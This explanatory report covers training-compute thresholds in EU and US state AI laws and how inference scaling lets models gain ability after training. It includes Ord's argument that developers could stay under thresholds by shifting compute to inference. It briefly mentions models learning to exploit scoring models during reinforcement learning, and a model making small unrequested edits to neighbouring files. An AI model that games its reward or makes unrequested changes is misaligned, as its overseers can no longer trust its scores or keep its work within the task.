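# The shift from training compute to inference compute and what it does to compute thresholds

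## What is a training-compute threshold, and why do laws use one?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set by a law or policy, above which the developer of an AI model takes on special safety duties. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. Legislators chose this measure when the most dependable way to make a language model more capable was to train a bigger one on more data, which takes computation that a developer can count.

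Since late 2024, much new ability has also come from computation used after training, while a model generates an answer. The thresholds do not count that computation. How much this matters depends on what the thresholds measure and what legislators wanted them to do.

### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A threshold counts total operations, not operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

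A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. It reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce errors. Post-training includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. Running the trained model is called inference. The model reads a user's tokens and produces new ones without changing its parameters.

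Two rules of thumb turn this into arithmetic. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Hence:

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Training needs the same forward pass through the model, and then a backward pass that works out how far each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, which brings the total to six operations:

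training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The training formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer it as one way for companies to estimate their training compute. A company may instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Either way, the Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, the formula should count only those.

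Training a model with 10^11 parameters (100 billion) on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens (17 trillion) takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just above the European threshold and about a tenth of the American one. Ten thousand A100s running at half their peak speed would need about eleven weeks to train it.

Running the same model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, about one fifty-billionth of the training compute. But every answer adds to the total. Because training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, in this case about 5 × 10^13. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the model would reach that total in under two months. For widely used systems, cumulative inference compute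 can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

### From computation to capability

A count of operations would be of little interest to a legislator if it told nothing about what a model can do. The link comes from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing their loss. Loss measures the error in a model's predictions, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.054:

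loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.054

Under this law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%. The improvement is modest, but its predictability is useful to a regulator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor below which loss cannot fall, and cautions that the law is a local empirical fit and not a theorem. Different experimental conditions give different slopes.

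Developers can use more compute to train a larger model or to train on more data, and researchers have disagreed about the best split. Kaplan and colleagues estimated, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, that the ideal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a model would then be more than five times as large but trained on less than twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this approach trained models on too little data. They predicted that a model a quarter of the size of an earlier one, Gopher, would do better with the same compute if trained on four times the tokens. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and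 it outperformed Gopher.

The worked example above has 170 tokens per parameter, far beyond that ratio. One reason to train a model on so many tokens is to reduce the compute needed for inference. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a model of 7 billion parameters, trained on 276 billion tokens and then run for 200 billion more. A model of 5.4 billion parameters reaches the same loss if it trains on 367 billion tokens, and it uses 2.6% less compute for training and inference combined. The smaller model takes slightly more compute to train but less for each token afterward. Developers were therefore already considering inference when they decided how to use their training compute, before anyone used inference to make models reason at length.

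A single figure for training compute covers both the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it, and the European Commission gives this as a reason for using compute as a legal measure. A limit on parameters alone would miss a small model trained for a very long time.

The relationship between loss and practical ability is less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to show how abilities can appear without warning. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a measure giving credit for near misses would show steady progress. This is a fair point about measurement, but it is of limited help to a regulator, because a cyberattack also either works or fails. If anything, unpredictable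 jumps are a reason to look closely at any model trained on more compute than its predecessors.

### The case for the proxy, and its limits

In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford made the fullest case for training-compute thresholds. They first argued that more training compute is associated with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. The potential for harm grows because people can misuse a more capable model for worse ends and because more people will come to rely on it.

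They also argued that a developer can calculate training compute before releasing a model, and can estimate it before training even starts, because a run on tens of thousands of chips needs a budget. Developers can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then it may already be worth stealing. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can also check the figure without seeing the developer's data or design.

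They also argued that compute is hard to game. A company might tune a model to score badly on a benchmark without reducing its real abilities, but if it cuts training compute while keeping the same design and training method, it gets a weaker model. This argument weakens if a developer can train a model below the threshold and recover the lost ability by using more compute when the model runs, because the developer then gives up much less by staying under the threshold.

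The last consideration was fairness to small developers. Compute costs money, so a high threshold covers only organisations that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final pre-training run. But they also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold gradually starts to cover smaller firms.

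They still called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because each link in the chain from compute to loss to capability to risk is imperfect. They concluded that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve attention. Crossing it should alert the regulator and oblige the developer to investigate. Apart from a few initial precautions, which the developer may later drop, the required protective measures should depend on the results of tests and risk assessments. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Having that many users gives the regulator a reason to examine a platform, though it does not show that the platform is harmful.

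This caveat addresses much of the criticism. In a 2024 critique that Heim and Koessler discuss, Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. A filter can tolerate many errors, particularly if it catches harmless models, because later tests can clear them. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the model may never undergo the tests that would reveal the danger.

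They acknowledged that pre-training might become less important to a model's final capabilities, but they expected any such change to be gradual. They also thought that improvements made after pre-training were unlikely to let a model match one pre-trained on orders of magnitude more compute. The first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, arrived a few months later.

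### The European rule

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model falls into that class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal test is capability, but the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets it. Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the figure as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can change it, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original number.

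A developer estimates its model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promised safeguards do not support this argument, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of users.

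Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, which brings lighter duties such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

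The European threshold covers many more models than it once did. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name only a handful above it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33, from 12 developers. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) compares that figure with the "far fewer" models above 10^26.

### The American state rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

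Crossing the compute threshold alone brings fairly light duties. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

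Only the large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how they test for dangerous capabilities, secure their models and decide on release. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The revenue test serves part of the purpose that Heim and Koessler assigned to compute, since a small company that trained an enormous model would have to publish a transparency report but not a safety framework.

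New York and Illinois copied the definitions almost word for word. In all three states, the compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois's act, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other.

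Neither law is in force yet. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
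| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Yes |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the common approach as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This is close to the filter Heim and Koessler had in mind, in which the threshold identifies developers that may need scrutiny and each developer's own assessments largely determine what it does next. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that legislators in California and in Congress proposed going further in November 2026.

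California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions in case they become outdated. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler list both among the advantages of training compute, so any replacement will need to do well on them too. The legislature also acknowledged in the act's opening findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

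### The revoked federal order, and the missing trigger

The 10^26 figure first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers planning or training a model above that threshold had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general threshold was aimed at future models, and as late as July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that met it. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, and no federal threshold has replaced it.

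The order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity, measured in operations per second. The same chips can train a model or run one, so this requirement covered hardware regardless of its use. The current EU and state thresholds have no equivalent. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, compared existing threshold regimes and found none that imposes an obligation based on inference compute.

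Once a model has crossed the threshold, its developer's duties also cover inference. California's large developers must assess the risks of using their own models internally, and European providers must manage systemic risk for as long as a model remains in use. But the amount of inference never takes a model over the threshold. A developer that spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training stays below the European threshold whether its model writes a thousand tokens or ten million to answer a question.

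## How do models gain ability from computation at the time of use?

A trained model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, however hard the question is. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the calculation runs again. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 passes through the parameters, as Hallie (2026) explains for Anthropic's models in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. To spend more computation on a question with the same model, a developer has to make it process more tokens. The model can write a longer answer or many separate answers, and a second model can read and score the first model's answers.

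Researchers call this inference scaling or test-time scaling. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large recent gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science to it, but adds that larger training runs also continued to help.

The simplest method only requires changing the prompt. If a user adds "Let's think step by step" to a question, many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps because every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. A model that multiplies two large numbers in one go has to produce the first digit of the answer immediately. If it writes down the partial products first, it can read them back and add them. But the models of early 2024 gained little from being told to keep going and correct their own mistakes,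 so much of the early research gave models more attempts instead of longer ones.

### Repeated sampling

The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same question produces different answers on different runs. Suppose one try succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

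With p = 1%, a hundred tries give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a model has a small chance p of solving a problem on each try, about 1/p tries give it a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once. A problem that the model solves a hundredth as often needs about a hundred times as many tries to reach the same chance, and if p is zero, more tries don't help.

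In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, changes with the number of samples. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on two sets of mathematics word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming-contest problems. They also ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times per issue on SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real issues reported in open-source software. Each run was a whole session of reading and editing code. Coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

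The formula helps to interpret that result. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every issue, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. In fact 44% remained unsolved, so on most of those the chance per attempt was probably below 1%. Problems differ enormously in p, and for this reason coverage climbs gradually across a benchmark: each tenfold increase in samples brings another band of harder problems within reach. Brown and colleagues could usually fit the curve with

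coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative constants that depend on the model and the task. The fit is looser than for training scaling laws, and for the smaller Llama model on formal proofs it was poor.

Weak models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the programming contest problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia, an older model family that had probably seen little code in training, solved none of them with any number of samples tried. Repeated sampling can also save money. In the same software framework, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue by the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

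### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the model's answers is correct, but someone who wants to use a correct answer has to know which one it is. A proof checker can identify a correct formal proof. Developers can run tests on code, though these are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, and that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

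Word problems have no such checker. The researchers calculated coverage using an answer key, which an ordinary user doesn't have. For the smaller Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried to pick the answer without the key, using a majority vote, a second model's scores, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The researchers also read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on the easier set of word problems, and they judged more than 90% of them sound, so most of the correct samples were not lucky guesses.

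Majority voting picks the model's most common answer, so it fails when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. A vote among a hundred tries is then almost certain to be right. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, a vote among a hundred tries will usually pick the mistake, and a vote among a thousand almost always will. In that case, voting does worse than a single try. Repeated sampling is good at producing rare correct answers, but they never win a vote. Once there are enough samples to show which answer is most common, more votes change nothing, and in the experiments the gains had stopped by about 100 samples.

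Extra inference may therefore help a great deal with a dangerous task or almost not at all, depending on how easily the person or program running the model can test the result. An attacker can test an exploit on a copy of the software, but checking a new laboratory procedure takes materials and time. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, likewise expects the largest gains on tasks with objectively verifiable solutions, such as some kinds of mathematics and programming. He also suggests looking for tasks that take people a long time or call for methodical reasoning.

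### Search guided by a scoring model

Where no checker exists, developers can train a model to stand in for one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how best to use such a model, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 MATH problems. Their scoring model, called a process reward model, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to end correctly. To train it without human graders, they had the language model complete solutions many times from each intermediate step and estimated how often it reached the right answer.

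The paper compared three ways of using the scores. In best-of-N, the language model writes N complete solutions and the scoring model rates them. The method then adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same final answer and selects the answer with the highest total. Beam search scores each step as the solutions are being written. With 16 beams and a width of four, for example, the language model writes 16 possible first steps, the scoring model keeps the best four, and the language model writes four possible next steps for each. This repeats until the solutions are complete, so little computation goes into solutions that started badly. In lookahead search, the language model writes a few steps beyond each step before it is scored, and the scoring model rates the point those extra steps reach.

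Beam search did best when the budget was small. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions per problem, its advantage shrank, and it often fell behind best-of-N. Lookahead search, the most elaborate method, generally did worst for the same amount of computation. Snell and colleagues attribute this to errors in the scoring model. A thorough search will find solutions that score well but are wrong, and some of the solutions in their experiments ended in repetitive, empty steps or were only one or two steps long. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, so the quality of the checker limits how much search is useful.

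They also tested revision, in which the model reads its earlier attempts and writes another. Because prompting alone worked badly, they fine-tuned the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its accuracy improved with each revision, even beyond the four it had seen in training. But it turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers still needed a vote or a scoring model to choose among the versions.

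The best method depended on difficulty. On easy questions, where the first attempt is usually close, using all the computation for revisions worked best. On harder questions, a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked better, because the first approach may be wrong altogether. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of questions. By choosing the method according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues could match or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example with 64 samples instead of 256. This somewhat overstates the saving, since they estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and did not count that computation. On questions where the model already had some success, extra inference could also help it outperform a model about 14 times larger.

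*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported a more extreme contrast. A model with one billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems after researchers tuned the search to the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the question.

Long chains and parallel attempts also differ in cost. The rule of two operations per parameter for each token leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text. Brown and colleagues include it in their estimate:

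inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × tokens of context)

Width here is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the second term is nearly as large as the first once the text reaches 50,000 tokens, so each further token takes almost twice as much computation as the first token did. Long chains are also slow, because the model must finish one token before it starts the next, whereas separate attempts can run side by side. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found in tests that a single long chain reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens, but parallel attempts with a majority vote could reach it up to 1.6 times faster.

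### Training models to use long chains

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, and hid its chain of thought from users. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to notice and correct mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt per problem, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% on average.

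The older methods still raised o1's scores. It reached 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts and 93% when a scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a vote among 64 attempts raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the usual 50 submissions per problem, chosen from many candidates with the help of tests and a scoring model, it earned 213 points, compared with about 156 for random choices. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and let the contest's grader check them all instead of selecting among them first, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

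OpenAI published two graphs with o1, one showing its AIME accuracy rising with the amount of reinforcement learning and the other with the amount of computation per question. Both plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy rose steadily as computation multiplied. OpenAI did not disclose how the training worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method, which produced similar behaviour.

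*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company began with a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems with checkable answers. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions. Simple rules scored them: a mathematics answer had to match the known result, and code had to pass tests. The training software then compared each solution's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

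If four of 16 solutions are right and each earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right solutions get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. When all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the problem has no effect. DeepSeek avoided using scoring models for this stage because it had seen models learn to exploit them, a weakness that Snell and colleagues also found with search.

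DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with rewards that depended only on the correctness and format of its answers. The company did not show the model how to reason or ask it to write more. Yet during 10,400 training steps, its chains of reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, it began to revisit earlier steps in them, and it used the word "wait" far more often. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. Its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further training stages to make the released model, R1.

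Training and inference scaling depend closely on each other. After step 8,200 of the run, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the average length and the accuracy jumped. The model had learned to use long solutions, so the higher limit let it solve more problems. Without such training, extra tokens are often wasted, as the failed attempts to make older models correct themselves had shown. Training also reduces the number of samples needed to solve a problem. If it raises the chance of success per try from 0.01% to 1%, a hundred tries are about as likely to produce a success as ten thousand were before. Training itself also uses a lot of inference, because the model has to write every solution it learns from.

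Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improves models most on the kinds of problems they were trained on. OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

### What 172 times the computation bought

In December 2024, OpenAI let the non-profit ARC Prize test a preview of its next model, o3. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark made up of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o had scored only 5%.

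ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on the same 100 puzzles. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 samples, and about 172 times the computation, it scored 87.5%. At the prices ARC Prize later used for its estimates, a puzzle cost about $26 in the first run and $4,560 in the second. Paying a person cost about $5 per puzzle.

The small run used 33.5 million tokens and the large one 5.7 billion, but both used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the entire increase came from more samples rather than longer ones. How o3 combined its samples is unknown. The increase roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 24% to 12.5%. The gain from GPT-4o to the small run was far larger, but it came from a different kind of model that also used far more tokens. Part of that gain may also reflect practice on similar material, because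 OpenAI had trained the preview on most of the benchmark's public training puzzles.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computation available to it. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. Answers that took longer were more often wrong, but hard puzzles take longer and also produce more errors, so this doesn't show that the extra time did harm. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, the model scored below 3% at both the low and medium settings. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90% on that benchmark.

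### Agents that act, observe and retry

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, by software that runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. If a test fails, the error message becomes part of the input for the next attempt. Each turn of the loop uses more tokens but gives the agent information from outside itself. On many tasks, the agent can therefore check its work by trying it out, while a model that only writes text has to find its errors by rereading.

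Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports how tools and inference compute affect scores on a benchmark called BenchCAD. The model sees pictures of a mechanical part and must write a program that reproduces its shape. The score measures how far the two shapes overlap, from 0 to 1. Fable 5.1 scored 0.44 without tools and 0.84 when it could run code and inspect its intermediate results. Extra inference compute raised the score more with tools than without them. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of very long engineering and research tasks, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a single task.

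Several agents can share a job. Anthropic tested this on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation, without the source code. In one arrangement, five equal agents worked in parallel, exchanged messages and shared code. In another, a lead agent started as many subagents as it needed and gave them instructions. Each agent could use up to one million tokens. The team of five reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent took, and the lead agent with subagents achieved the highest final score. Both used more tokens than the single agent to reach the same score, so for much of the run the extra computation made the work faster. Anthropic calculated these times from token counts and standard processing speeds.

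Such teams have since grown. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that, in the company's own tests, worked for days on loosely defined engineering problems and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. If each of a thousand agents used a million tokens, one job would use a billion tokens, about a sixth of what o3 used on all 100 ARC puzzles in the higher-compute run.

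### Effort settings and token budgets

Customers now choose how much inference to pay for. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* lists five effort settings for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) links these settings to business customers' growing concern about their AI bills.

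The model receives the effort setting along with the prompt, and Anthropic trains its models to respond to each level. In Anthropic's programming tool, Hallie writes, higher effort lengthens the reasoning and also leads the model to read more files, run more tests and get further through a task before it reports back. In her example, high effort produces about seven times as many tokens for the same prompt. Effort influences the number of tokens but doesn't limit it. For a firm limit, a developer can set a maximum, which cuts the response off even if it is unfinished. With a task budget, the model is trained to wrap up its work as it approaches the limit.

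Higher effort settings can raise a model's scores substantially. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max, according to Digital Applied (2026), a blog that took the figures from Anthropic's system card. The model had the same parameters and training compute at both settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed between about 5% and 6% at every setting, which suggests that how much a model gains from more effort depends on how its developer trained it.

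On other tests, scores rise less with effort. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at max on CursorBench, a set of typical programming jobs. Scores can also fall with more effort, as on FrontierCode as a whole, where Fable 5.1 did best at medium. Anthropic explains that the model's solutions kept becoming more correct at higher settings, but that it also made small unrequested changes, such as an extra comment in a neighbouring file, which the benchmark counts as failures. Scores based only on whether the code worked would have risen steadily, and someone using the model to write an exploit would have seen the same improvement.

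Benchmark results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the effort level used. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 with competing models gives each model's score at the highest available effort unless otherwise noted. A test at a lower setting could understate what a model can do for a user willing to pay more.

Adjustable effort also lets users concentrate computation on the questions that need it most. Ord points out that they can use a thousand times the normal amount on one deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else, while a model that costs ten times as much to run because of its size costs that much more on every question. But more effort doesn't always make up for using a smaller model. Hallie writes that in Anthropic's testing, Fable finished long, multi-step jobs that the company's smaller models could not complete at any effort setting.

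## How much training compute can extra inference replace?

On some tasks, a model with more inference compute can match one trained with more compute. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in early 2025 that a developer might therefore train a model below a regulatory threshold and use more compute when running it to match a model above the threshold.

### Ord's argument

Ord started from earlier estimates that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. He suggested a rule of thumb, which counts in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

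effective orders of magnitude ≈ orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ord concluded that such a model might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would be a tenth of the European threshold, but it would perform like a model well above the American one. The result is sensitive to the factor of 0.7, because the estimates he started from allow anything from 0.5 to 1, which puts the same model between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

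Multiplying inference compute by 10,000 for every user would be prohibitively expensive. Ord therefore expected the first threat to come from someone who multiplied it for only a few important tasks, perhaps by 100,000.

He also wrote that the main limitation is that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of inference can exceed, and that getting past it takes substantial research. A model at the level of GPT-4, given 100,000 times the compute, might be unable to use most of it. He thought the plateaus were moving quickly, because OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that any one model can use 10,000 times its normal compute. When ARC Prize tested o3 alone at different compute levels, the highest was 172 times the lowest.

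Ord softened the argument in a revised version that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He changed the heading about "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds to one about complicating it, and added that gains often level off once inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. His example of a 10^24 model needs four orders of magnitude more inference, which is near or beyond the edge of the range where the rule could hold.

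### Curves of equal capability

Much of the evidence behind the rule came from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who studied the trade-off for Epoch AI in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Their results can be drawn on a graph with training compute on one axis and inference compute per task on the other, both on logarithmic scales. A line connects all the combinations that reach the same performance. The line is closer to an L than to the straight, slanted line that would appear if inference could always replace training at a fixed rate. In the bend of the L, a developer can replace some training with inference. Along one arm, training is already as low as it can go for that level of performance, so more inference can't replace any more of it. Along the other, more training no longer reduces the inference needed.

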